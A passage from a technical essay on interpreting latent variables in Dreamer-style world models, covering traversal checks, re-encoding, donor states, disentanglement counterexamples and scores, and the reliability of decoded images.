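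Repeating the same change under several recurrent states helps to distinguish the explanations. The observer can include moments when the prior gives one value of the variable nearly all the probability, and others when it spreads the probability across several values, such as just before a serve. If switching A from "left" to "right" moves the ball only when the probability is spread out, the decoder probably takes the position from $h$ whenever $h$ contains it. If the ball never moves, another variable may be supplying its position, and changing both variables together would test that. The observer could also keep $z$ and take $h$ from a different recording, but this replaces one conflict with another.

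In a model whose decoder reads only $z$, such as *DreamFormer*, a conflict with $h$ can't explain why an expected change doesn't appear in the decoded output, but the other variables in $z$ can still be the cause.

### Categories that the encoder never chooses

*DreamFormer* attributes its near-certain posteriors and unused categories partly to the KL loss, which sums over twice as many variables as in the standard code and so penalizes the posterior more heavily at the same settings. To counter this, it rewards the posterior for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and raises the KL weights gradually over the first 250,000 steps.

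A posterior that is certain about every screen is not itself a problem for a traversal. The variable may choose category 3 with certainty for one screen and category 20 with certainty for the next. The trouble begins when it chooses category 3 for all of them. Two averages over recorded screens distinguish these cases:

$$I_i = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{h,x}[q(z_i \mid h, x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{h,x}\big[H(q(z_i \mid h, x))\big]$$

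Here $H$ is entropy. The first term is large if the variable uses many categories over the whole recording, and the second is large if its category is uncertain on individual screens. Their difference is the information the variable carries about the situation.

DreamFormer's entropy reward acts on the second term. The reward doesn't guarantee that the categories become useful, because a variable that spread its probability evenly over all 32 categories on every screen would get the full reward and carry no information. The larger code did raise the average number of tasks the robot completed in a chain of five, from 2.02 with 32 variables to 2.44, which suggests that the added variables carried some information.

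If the encoder never chooses a category, the decoder's image for it is an extrapolation. In the first layer that reads $z$, a category's column of weights receives a gradient only when that category is chosen. Otherwise the column keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training method reduces unused weights. The decoder then combines untrained weights with trained ones, so a striking image may result from the random starting values. Retraining the model from different starting values would show whether it does, although the new model's categories would be numbered differently.

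### Checking the probability of the new category

The easiest check is to look up the probability that the model gives to the new category. The prior, $p(z_i = k \mid h)$, measures how well the category fits the history, while the posterior, $q(z_i = k \mid h, x)$, measures how well it fits the screen that produced the base state. These can differ sharply. Just before a serve, for example, the prior may give "left" and "right" equal chances, while the posterior for the next screen rules out one of them. A low posterior is therefore expected when the edit is meant to depict something other than the recorded screen, so the prior is usually the better guide.

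DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its categorical probabilities, so with 32 categories no log probability can fall below −8.07. If the network gives one category a probability of one in ten thousand and another one in a hundred million, their log probabilities after mixing are about −7.80 and −8.07, and the ratio between the two probabilities shrinks from ten thousand to 1.3. An observer can read the network's output before the mixing, but this recovers less than it seems to, because the training loss also uses the mixed probabilities and so hardly distinguishes one very unlikely category from another.

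Because the prior ignores dependence between the variables, it may also give A = 3 a probability of 0.2, which passes the check, although A = 3 never occurs with B = 1. Counting how often the new category occurs with the current category of each other variable would catch this case. Covering every pair of 32 variables takes 496 tables like the one above. These counts can still miss three categories that never occur together even though each pair does. A network that predicts one variable from $h$ and all the others, like the masked prior of 2024, could catch such cases. An observer could train one on recorded codes without changing the world model.

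### Decoding the state and encoding it again

Another check uses the encoder. The observer decodes the altered state, encodes the resulting image and looks at whether the new category comes back. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed this idea for variational autoencoders and call the outcome a latent response. Writing $r(z)$ for the latent after decoding and re-encoding, they measure the effect of changing latent $j$ on latent $k$ as

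$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \big| r_k(z \text{ with } z_j \text{ replaced}) - r_k(z) \big|^2 \,\right]$$

The replacement is a random draw from the prior. When $j = k$, a value near 0 means the encoder can't detect the change in the image, and a value near 1 means it recovers the replacement almost exactly. When $j \neq k$, a value well above 0 means changing one latent also moved another. In a model of simple objects in a room, for example, changing latent 20, which mainly affected an object's size, also moved latent 4, which affected its shape, but changing latent 4 didn't move latent 20.

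Leeb and colleagues interpret this as the latent state returning to the region where real images lie. If an edit moves the state out of that region, decoding and re-encoding tends to bring it back, and other latent variables may have to change as well. In the Pong example, the decoder might turn A = 3, B = 1 into a normal screen with the ball on the right, which the encoder would then probably map to A = 3, B = 3.

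Dreamer's categories have no distances between them, so the observer would replace the squared difference with the probability of the new category, $q(z_i = k \mid h, \hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the decoded image. Counting the other variables that change also helps. Some may change only because the decoder reconstructs images imperfectly, so the base image needs to go through the same procedure for comparison.

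| Result of re-encoding | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The new category returns and the others stay | The image shows a change that the encoder recognizes |
| The new category returns and others change | The new category normally occurs with different values of those variables |
| The old category returns | $h$ or another variable supplies the feature, the decoder ignores the new category, or $h$ influenced the encoder |
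| Some third category returns | The image fits neither category well, or the encoder misread it |

The encoder also depends on $h$, a complication that Leeb and colleagues didn't face because their models have no recurrent state. When the image is ambiguous, the old $h$ may bias the encoder towards the old category. Their analysis also shows that the encoder can make errors on decoded images that differ from its training images, and a screen with two faint balls is one such image.

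An altered state may be unrealistic even if encoding its decoded picture returns the new category. The encoder and decoder were trained together, so the encoder may recover the category from a picture that the game could never display. A clean picture doesn't prove that the state is realistic either. In the model of objects in a room, real images formed ten tight clusters along two latents that set the floor's color, but the decoder also produced good images from points between the clusters.

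### Finding a real state with the same category

An observer can also search the recording for a donor, a real state with a similar $h$ in which the variable already has the new category. Copying a continuous latent's value from a donor ensures that the value is one the model produces. With a categorical variable, the copied row is the same one-hot vector that the traversal would have written, so the altered state is identical. The donor still provides evidence that the category occurs in a similar situation, and a real screen to compare with the decoded image.

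It isn't obvious how to measure similarity between two recurrent states, because many of their entries may vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. One option is to compare the priors the two states produce, since these are the states' predictions about the next code.

Even with a good donor, the altered state may not be natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for continuous states. Suppose all natural states lie in a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center and so outside the disc. The paper shows that exhaustive swapping must produce a state outside the natural set unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. For categorical variables, the equivalent condition is that every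 combination of the categories in use occurs. The Pong table fails this condition because it has three empty cells. For example, taking A from a donor with A = 3, B = 3 and B from a base state with A = 1, B = 1 gives A = 3, B = 1, which is one of the empty cells.

The best donor would match the base state in every variable except the edited one. The altered $z$ would then have occurred in a real state, and only $h$ would be slightly mismatched. Such donors may be scarce if, as in IRIS, even similar frames have very different codes. The observer can then copy several variables at once from a donor, but the image will show their combined effect.

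### The dispute over unusual states in language models

Interpretability researchers have argued over the same problem in language models. They often use activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a patch can change the output in the expected way through a route the model doesn't normally use.

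They illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units, whose values are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third:

$$y = 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Now suppose that the patch copies the component along the diagonal between these two units from a run on $x'$. The hidden values become

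$$\left( \frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x \right)$$

and the output becomes $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input, yet it worked by activating a unit that is zero on every real input.

They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, as it completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Patching a single direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although replacing the layer's whole activation didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that had no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction at another location kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

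In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about the geometry of representations. They applied the same test to the small network's third unit, which does carry the signal. The unit kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would wrongly reject it. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers.

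The objection to the test is sound, and a large drop alone can't show that a direction is misleading. The low share of changed answers is less decisive. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to each answer, so one part can matter even if altering it alone doesn't change the answer. The failure of the whole-layer patch is also harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on the disputed test.

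A categorical traversal doesn't search for a direction that produces a desired output, so it avoids one source of the problem. But picking the most striking of 992 altered images is also a search. An unused category can also behave like the second unit in the small network, with no effect on ordinary states but a visible effect when someone activates it.

Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including averages of differences between groups of inputs, produced unusual states in language models. They distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless to many claims if later computations cancel it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In a small network they built, for example, a patch produced the expected answer through a unit that was inactive on all natural inputs. An effect can also be invisible in one context but appear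 in another. They have no general method for identifying the pernicious cases, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested.

For Dreamer, an observer could record the range of each decoder unit's activation over many real states and flag altered states that push any unit outside its range. This would catch only the more obvious cases, because every unit may be within its range while the combination is unusual.

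### What an unusual state can still reveal

The decoder computes an image from any state, and its response to an unusual state still shows how the decoder behaves. The altered state therefore doesn't need to be realistic if the claim is only that changing A makes this decoder move the ball at this base state. A claim that the model uses A this way during play requires a state that is realistic, or at least close to real states. How the dynamics and the policy respond to the same edit is a separate question.

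Some questions about the decoder can be answered only with unusual states. Because the random tokens in Δ-IRIS were wrong for their frames, the test showed which features the decoder could supply without correct ones. Grant and colleagues likewise note that a researcher may want to push a network in a direction that should have no effect, to test whether that is true.

The two variables in the Pong example are another such case. A and B agree in 960 of the 1,000 frames, so ordinary recordings contain little evidence about which of them the decoder relies on. Setting A to "right" and B to "left", and then the reverse, makes them disagree. If the ball follows A in both cases and under several recurrent states, the decoder gives A more weight in those states, even though the encoder never produces either combination.

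## Does one variable changing one feature show that the model separates that feature?

Even if an altered state passes every check for realism, and changing one variable moves an object in the decoded image and alters nothing else, the model may not have a separate variable for position. Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, count disentanglement as good if a traversed variable affects only one meaningful factor, and count the factors as still entangled if it affects several. This rule can fail in a model with only two variables and four possible images.

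### An object whose position depends on two variables

Let $a$ and $b$ be two variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The decoder draws one object according to

$$\text{position} = a \text{ XOR } b, \qquad \text{color} = b$$

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. Position is 0 for left and 1 for right, and color is 0 for red and 1 for blue.

| $a$ | $b$ | Image | After changing $a$ | After changing $b$ |
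|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Red, left | Red, right | Blue, right |
| 1 | 0 | Red, right | Red, left | Blue, left |
| 0 | 1 | Blue, right | Blue, left | Red, left |
| 1 | 1 | Blue, left | Blue, right | Red, right |

The variable $a$ encodes whether position and color match, counting left with red and right with blue as matches. Changing $a$ always moves the object and never recolors it, as changing a position variable would. But without $b$, the value of $a$ carries no information about position, because $a = 1$ puts the object on the right when $b = 0$ and on the left when $b = 1$.

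Changing $b$ alters both features, so Wang and Yao's rule would count it as entangled. Yet $b$ is the only variable here that always corresponds to a single feature, because $b = 1$ means blue in every state. The rule also accepts a variable that does not always correspond to a single feature.

### How many codes fit the same images

As in the simplified Pong with four scenes, only 8 of the $4! = 24$ possible codes give each feature its own variable. In each of the other 16, one variable records a feature and the other records whether the two features match.

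If changing $a$ moves the object and never recolors it, 8 of the 24 codes remain possible. In 4 of them $a$ records position, and in the other 4 it records the match. If all the codes were initially equally likely, the label "position" has a 50% chance of being right. Changing $b$ as well would distinguish the two cases, since $b$ changes the color without moving the object only if $a$ records position.

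With three binary variables and three binary features, traversing every variable from one base state is no longer enough to show that the model separates the features. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ codes, of which $3! \times 2^3 = 48$ keep the features separate. The traversals decode only four of the eight states, so even if each variable changes a different feature, the other four images can go with the other four states in 24 ways, only one of which keeps the features separate. The observer could rule out the other 23 by repeating the traversals from all eight base states, but a Dreamer model has far too many states for that.

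With a uniform prior and sufficiently flexible networks, all 24 codes for the two-variable example have the same training loss, so training does not favor the 8 that separate the features.

### What could favor separate variables in Dreamer

Dreamer's prior depends on $h$ and draws each variable independently, so the KL term can differ between codes. If the encoder puts all its probability on one code for every screen, the average KL term can't fall below the sum of the variables' entropies given $h$. The table gives this minimum in bits for four kinds of moment, without DreamerV3's uniform mixture.

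| What $h$ leaves uncertain | Separate code | XOR code |
|---|---|---|
| Position only, with a 90% chance of right | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Color only, with equal chances | 1 | 2 |
| Both, independently, with the same chances as above | 1.47 | 2 |
| Red on the left or blue on the right, with equal chances | 2 | 1 |

The separate code uses fewer bits when color is uncertain and position is at least partly predictable. If an object keeps its color throughout an episode, as in the first row, both codes use the same number of bits. In the last row, the game links the two features, and the XOR code uses fewer bits because $a$ is always 0. DreamerV3's loss also favors neither code when the whole KL term is below its floor of 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

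The separate code may also have an advantage if networks learn simpler functions more readily. The first linear layer that reads two one-hot rows adds a contribution from $a$ to a contribution from $b$. That sum is enough to recover position from the separate code, but recovering it from the XOR code requires a nonlinear layer. Dreamer's decoder and dynamics model both have nonlinear layers, though, so either can use the XOR code too.

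Actions could also help if the model were given a list of what each one changed. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) studies image sequences in which outside interventions alter some factors. It proves that if two factors are only ever altered together, or never altered, then in some environments no method can identify them uniquely from the images and the list of altered factors. In its example, a ball's horizontal and vertical positions follow Gaussian distributions with constant variance, so the axes can rotate as in a VAE.

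CITRIS avoids the problem by receiving a list of the altered factors at every step and giving each group of latents a prior that depends on only one entry in the list. Dreamer receives the agent's action but no such list. The prior of every categorical variable in Dreamer depends on $h$, which contains past actions, so no variable is reserved for the effects of one action.

### The impossibility theorem

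Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result for continuous latents. Take two or more latents with a probability density that factorizes:

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i), \qquad d > 1$$

There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

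$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Changing any one entry of $z$ therefore changes every entry of $f(z)$. A decoder that first undoes $f$ produces the same distribution of images from $f(z)$ as the original decoder does from $z$. Images alone don't determine which set of latents generated them, so a representation learned only from images must be entangled with at least one of the two sets.

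The theorem doesn't rule out disentangled representations in practice. It covers arbitrary generative models, whereas real environments have structure that a suitable network might exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires favorable biases in both the model and the data. They also suggest using weak labels, interaction and temporal structure, and Dreamer has the last two. The theorem doesn't cover categorical variables, because they have no density. The 16 mixed codes show the same thing for two binary variables with a uniform prior, but neither argument establishes what happens with a prior that depends on $h$.

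Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the VAE on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and its regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the better models. All of these models had Gaussian latents rather than categorical ones, but the result is still a good reason to train a Dreamer model several times before concluding that its training method separates a feature.

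### Do discrete latents help?

*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* argues that discrete latents are less prone to mixing features, partly because they can't rotate freely as Gaussian latents can. The rest of the argument depends on ordering the categories. Friede and colleagues convert category $j$ of $m$ into the number

$$\frac{j-1}{m-1}$$

so five categories become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. During training, a sample can be a blend of categories. A blend of categories 2 and 4 may land on the number for category 3, which is harmful if category 3 stands for a very different image. The reconstruction loss therefore encourages the model to give similar images neighboring categories.

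With several variables, the codes form a grid. The nearest neighbors of a code differ from it by one step in one variable, and a step that changes two or more variables is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If similar images have neighboring codes, a small change in one feature will tend to change only one variable.

The experiments partly support this. Across six datasets and six scores, the plain discrete VAE beat the plain Gaussian one in 31 of 36 comparisons. On the mutual information gap, a score explained below that runs from 0% to 100%, the discrete model's median ranged from 8.5% to 28.8%. Adding a penalty on dependence between the latents raised the range to between 14.9% and 42.4%, which is still far from full separation. Even in the semi-supervised traversals, where color, size and camera angle changed separately, the object's shape and the robot arm's position remained partly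 entangled.

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) also used ordered values. Its autoencoder rounds each latent to the nearest of ten numbers learned for that latent. It was trained with unusually strong weight decay, which penalizes large network weights. Using a small set of reusable values is meant to encourage the decoder to give each value a consistent meaning.

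Hsu and colleagues measured modularity, which is 1 when each latent carries information about only one feature. Averaged over four datasets, it was 0.76 for their model, 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.40 for an ordinary autoencoder. Without the strong weight decay, their model's modularity fell to 0.63, so rounding was only part of the cause of the higher score. They say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks may suit it, since the features in those datasets are discrete too.

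### Whether the argument reaches unordered categories

Dreamer's one-hot categories can't rotate either, but they are all equally far apart, so the argument about similar images in neighboring categories doesn't apply. Friede and colleagues introduced the ordered numbers because one-hot vectors have no neighboring categories.

Dreamer's code does have a weaker kind of neighborhood across variables, since two codes that differ in one variable are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and two that differ in two variables are 2 apart. This could matter because DreamerV3 mixes a 1% uniform distribution into each variable's probabilities, which occasionally changes a category at random, usually in only one variable at a time. The reconstruction loss favors codes in which such a change does little damage to the image. In the XOR code, a random change in $b$ both moves and recolors the object, whereas no change in a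 single variable does both in the separate code.

This advantage depends on how the loss measures the difference between images. Suppose the object is pure red or pure blue on a black background, and its two positions don't overlap. With squared error summed over the color channels, recoloring the object produces an error of 2 per object pixel. Moving it produces the same error, 1 at the old position and 1 at the new one, whether or not its color also changes. All four images are therefore equally far apart, so the loss from an accidental change is the same under all 24 codes.

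Hsu and colleagues tested a model with unordered codes, a VQ-VAE, which chooses vectors from one shared codebook as IRIS does. Its modularity was 0.58, well above the ordinary autoencoder's 0.40 and about equal to β-VAE's. With strong weight decay, it came fairly close to their own model. Ordered values may therefore not be essential for separating features. But the VQ-VAE encodes single images and has no recurrent state, so the result is only weak evidence about Dreamer.

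### Separation that comes from the data

Michlo, Klein and James describe a larger-scale version of the equal distances in the red-and-blue example in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. They argue that a VAE often appears to separate features because of how its reconstruction loss measures the distance between images. Random sampling in the latent space causes mistakes, and the VAE reduces the resulting loss by placing images close together when the pixel error between them is small. In common benchmark datasets, a small change in size or position also causes a small pixel error, so the model can recover a feature's order from pixel distances alone.

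To test this, they built a dataset, XYSquares, in which pixel distances don't reveal the order. Each image has a red, a green and a blue square on an 8-by-8 grid. A square that moves to another grid position never overlaps its old one, so a move of one step causes the same pixel error as a move of seven. People can easily name the six features, the horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares. Yet β-VAE separated them very poorly, and so did Ada-GVAE, a method that also learns from pairs of images that share some features.

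Separation improved when Michlo and colleagues moved the grid positions closer together so that the squares overlapped. Separation of the original images' features also improved when they added a loss on blurred versions, in which nearby squares overlap. Both changes left the six features the same. This is good evidence that the data and the reconstruction loss jointly influence which features a VAE separates.

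*Unpicking Data at the Seams* (Allen, 2024) gives a larger role to the encoder's usual assumption that the latents are independent given an image. It shows that in a linear model this assumption determines the latent axes, apart from their order and signs, and derives a similar result for nonlinear Gaussian VAEs under certain assumptions. XYSquares isn't a counterexample, because the analysis assumes that images vary smoothly with the latents, and XYSquares has no images between grid positions.

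Both explanations concern Gaussian latents, but parts of each may carry over to Dreamer. DreamerV2 also trains on squared pixel error, so a game whose objects jump a whole tile at a time may do less to help the model separate features than one with smooth motion. Dreamer's encoder also draws its variables independently given the screen and $h$. If, for example, darkness hides the object's color but not its position, $a$ and $b$ in the XOR code would have to change together, and independent draws would put the object in the wrong place half the time. This reason to prefer the separate code disappears when the encoder is certain.

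### Repeating and combining changes

Repeating a traversal from many base states helps only if the observer records the feature's value for each category. In the XOR example, changing $a$ moves the object and leaves its color alone at every base state, so counting which features change would not distinguish the XOR code from the separate code. Setting $a = 1$ puts the object in the same place every time with the separate code, but with the XOR code it puts the object on the right from red base states and on the left from blue ones.

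The sample must also be varied enough. If 90% of the recorded frames show a red object, $a = 1$ will give "right" in 90% of cases, and the blue exceptions may look like decoding errors. Sorting the results by the other features, or by the categories of the other variables, makes this pattern easier to see.

Changing two variables together tests for an interaction directly. The observer can reuse the earlier quantity that is zero when the effects of two changes add, but should calculate it from the measured feature instead of the pixels. The pixel version isn't zero even for the separate code, because moving the object changes which pixels are recolored. Let $f(a, b)$ be the object's position in the decoded image, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Then $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ is $1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$ for the separate code and $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$ for the XOR code. For a feature with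 no numerical scale, the observer can check whether each category of $a$ gives the same feature value under every category of $b$.

A variable can affect several features even if it doesn't interact with the other variables. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found this pattern in the features of two language models. They labeled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for internal features that represented these four concepts. Most features predicted only one concept. But when they altered the best feature for one concept, other concepts often changed as well, even though the features hardly interacted. Similarly, one variable in a world model could move the ball and darken the background by the same amounts whatever values the other variables take.

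### Scores that use the true features

When the true features are known, as they are in many games, a score can summarize how they relate to the variables. The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, finds the two variables that carry the most information about each feature and takes the difference. For features $v_1, \ldots, v_F$,

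$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{k=1}^{F} \frac{I(z_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(z_j; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here $z_{j_k}$ is the variable with the most information about $v_k$. In the XOR code, neither variable alone has any information about position, so the gap for position is 0. The gap for color is 1, and the MIG is 0.5.

The DCI scores, which Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out and extend, start by training a predictor of the features from the variables. Let $R_{ik}$ be the share of variable $i$ in predicting feature $k$, so that the shares for each feature sum to 1. Dividing by the variable's total gives $P_{ik} = R_{ik} / \sum_l R_{il}$. With $N$ variables, disentanglement and completeness are

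$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{F} P_{ik} \log_F P_{ik}, \qquad C_k = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{ik} \log_N R_{ik}$$

$D_i$ is 1 when variable $i$ helps to predict only one feature, and $C_k$ is 1 when only one variable helps to predict feature $k$. The overall $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each variable's average share, and the overall $C$ is the unweighted average of the $C_k$. Informativeness, the I in DCI, measures how accurate the predictions are.

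The table applies these scores to four codes for the red or blue object. The XOR code's scores hold if the predictor gives $a$ and $b$ equal shares for position.

| Code | MIG | $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable for position and one for color | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The XOR code | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| One four-category variable for both features, and one unused variable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical variables for position and one for color | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |

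The MIG gives a perfect score to the code that puts both features in one variable. *FAVAE* (2019) reports the same failure on simple data and excludes such cases from its experiments. The MIG also gives the XOR code the same score as a code that stores position twice. Dreamer's 32 variables may well store some features more than once, so a low MIG is weak evidence that they mix features. $D$ distinguishes these cases better, but its score for a single variable can still mislead. In the XOR code, $a$ gets a perfect $D_a = 1$, and the low total comes from $b$, which scores 0.08.

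The results also depend on the data and the predictor. If blue objects appear in 10% of frames instead of half, the MIG of the XOR code rises from 0.5 to 0.77, although the decoder is unchanged. A random forest can recover position from the XOR code, but a linear predictor can't recover it at all. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that different scores don't always agree on which models are disentangled. For Dreamer, the observer should also calculate how well $h$ alone predicts each feature, since a score for $z$ doesn't measure anything stored only in $h$.

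### The triplet test

Lippe and colleagues introduced a test that combines true features with decoded images. It has five steps:

1. Choose two images and decide which features to take from each.
2. Render a third image with that combination of features.
3. Encode the first two images and combine their latents in the same way.
4. Decode the combined latents.
5. Use a separately trained network to read the features from the decoded image, and compare them with those of the third image.

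The XOR code fails this test if the observer has labeled $a$ "position" and $b$ "color". Let image 1 show a blue object on the left, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and let image 2 show a red object on the right, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Combining the position from image 1 with the color from image 2 should give a red object on the left. But the combined code takes $a = 1$ from image 1 and $b = 0$ from image 2, which decodes to a red object on the right. The code fails whenever the two images differ in color, which happens in half of all random pairs.

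On rendered images of a teapot, the version of CITRIS with a pretrained autoencoder had an average error of 0.04, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. One comparison model had errors of about 0.1 for the teapot's position but at least 0.7 for its two rotation angles, so the test can also reveal which features a model fails to separate.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) notes that the test requires the true factors and an additional dataset, so recorded play alone is not enough. In that study, CITRIS failed to recover the factors of a simple physical system and also failed on synthetic images of it. In a video game, an observer who can set the internal state could render the third image directly.

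For Dreamer, the observer also has to choose a recurrent state, $h$. If $h$ comes from image 2 and the position variables come from image 1, the decoder may use the position in $h$ and draw the object where it was in image 2. A success is then stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that the copied variables can override the position in $h$ without changing the other features. After a failure, repeating the test with $h$ from image 1 helps show whether the variables mix features or the decoder is taking the position from $h$.

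## How reliably can the decoded images be read?

A network reads features from the decoded images in the triplet test, and a person reads them in an ordinary traversal. Either can misread an image even if the model separates its features perfectly, partly because a decoded image is usually an average of several possible screens.

### Blur and faint copies

Because DreamerV2's decoder outputs a Gaussian mean and trains on squared error, the best value it can give pixel $p$ is the average over all the screens that fit the latent state:

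$$\hat{x}_p = \mathbb{E}[x_p \mid h, z]$$

If a white ball has a 70% chance of being on the left and a 30% chance of being on the right, the ideal decoder draws two balls, with brightness 0.7 and 0.3. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 20 separate places, it appears in each with a brightness of 0.05, which is almost invisible. A missing ball can therefore mean either that the state contains no ball or that it leaves the ball's position uncertain. Sampling from the Gaussian wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it would add separate noise to every pixel instead of choosing one place for the ball.

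*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Boxing. Its agent, DIAMOND, predicts each frame by removing noise from an image. With a single noise-removal step, the prediction is an average of the possible frames, so the opponent, whose moves are unpredictable, is blurred. The agent's own boxer is sharp because the model receives the agent's actions. With several steps, the model produces one of the possible frames, and both boxers are sharp.

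Dreamer's decoder works in a single pass, but the model selects the categories before decoding, so if a variable records which side the ball is on, each of its categories can produce a sharp ball. A ball that is sharp in the base image and faint after the edit suggests that the new category conflicts with $h$ or with another variable. If the ball is faint in both images, the latent state may not specify its position precisely, or the decoder may draw it badly.

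### Why pixel measures mislead

Ranking the 992 altered images per base state by their mean absolute difference from the base image can put a barely visible change above the movement of an object. In an 8 by 8 image with one white pixel on a black background, moving the white pixel changes two pixels fully, so the mean absolute change is $2/64 = 0.031$. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 is barely visible but scores 0.05.

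The table repeats the comparison for images of 64 by 64 pixels, the size DreamerV2 uses. The last measure is the share of white pixels that the two images don't have in common, after each pixel is set to black or white at a threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | Object moves, 8 × 8 | Image brightens, 8 × 8 | Object moves, 64 × 64 | Image brightens, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 0.031 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
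| Mean squared change | 0.031 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Largest change in one pixel | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| White pixels not in common | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squaring the change fixes the ranking in the small image but not in the larger one. The last two measures rank the movement first at both sizes, but a single stray pixel can give the largest possible change, and the threshold removes any ball fainter than 0.5.

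A difference of a few pixels can also change what an image means. When Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND with IRIS in the game Asterix, IRIS drew an enemy in one frame, a reward in its place in the next, and then an enemy again. An agent should avoid the enemy and collect the reward, yet the two images are almost identical by any measure averaged over pixels.

### Difference maps, detectors and predictors

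A difference map, the altered image minus the base image, shows every change, but a person has to interpret it. The display can mislead that person if the software scales each map to its own maximum, because a change of 0.01 in one map can then look as bright as a change of 1 in another. All the maps therefore need the same scale.

An object detector returns the ball's position and ignores the background, but it makes its own errors. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds only the brighter of two balls with brightness 0.7 and 0.3. A detector that returns the brightest spot finds a "ball" in every image, including those without one.

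An observer can also train a network on real screens to predict a feature, such as the ball's coordinates or whether the ball is in play. The network outputs a prediction for any image, so if an image shows two faint balls, it may output a point halfway between them.

Linear predictors may predict one object's position accurately and fail on another's. As a control for tests of models' internal states, Zhang trained linear predictors on the raw pixels of Breakout frames. The $R^2$ was 0.999 for the bat's position and −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average position.

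Researchers can measure a tool's own errors by running it on recorded screens and comparing the positions it reports with the true positions in the game's memory. Running it on the decoder's reconstructions of the same screens then shows how many errors the decoder adds. Images decoded from altered states may differ from both sets, so a person should still check a sample of them.

### When the decoder draws the ball badly

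In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents, including DreamerV3, and froze their world models. A separately trained policy then played inside each model for up to 512 steps. All five models made visible errors, and in the DreamerV3 example the ball disappeared. The agents' own policies had produced consistent-looking sequences, so someone who takes base states only from the agent's own imagination may miss these failures.

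These frames were predictions, not reconstructions of real screens, so either the dynamics or the decoder could have lost the ball. The study shows examples but doesn't count how often the ball vanished.

Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball contributed too little to the training loss. They marked its pixels in the recorded frames with SAM2, an image-segmentation model, and added a loss for that region:

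$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{p \in B} (\hat{x}_p - x_p)^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of the ball's pixels and $|B|$ is their number. The loss is zero for a frame without a ball. For DreamerV3, they multiplied this loss by the number of pixels in the image and weighted it by 0.1. If the ball covers two of the 4,096 pixels, an error in either one counts about 206 times as much as the same error elsewhere.

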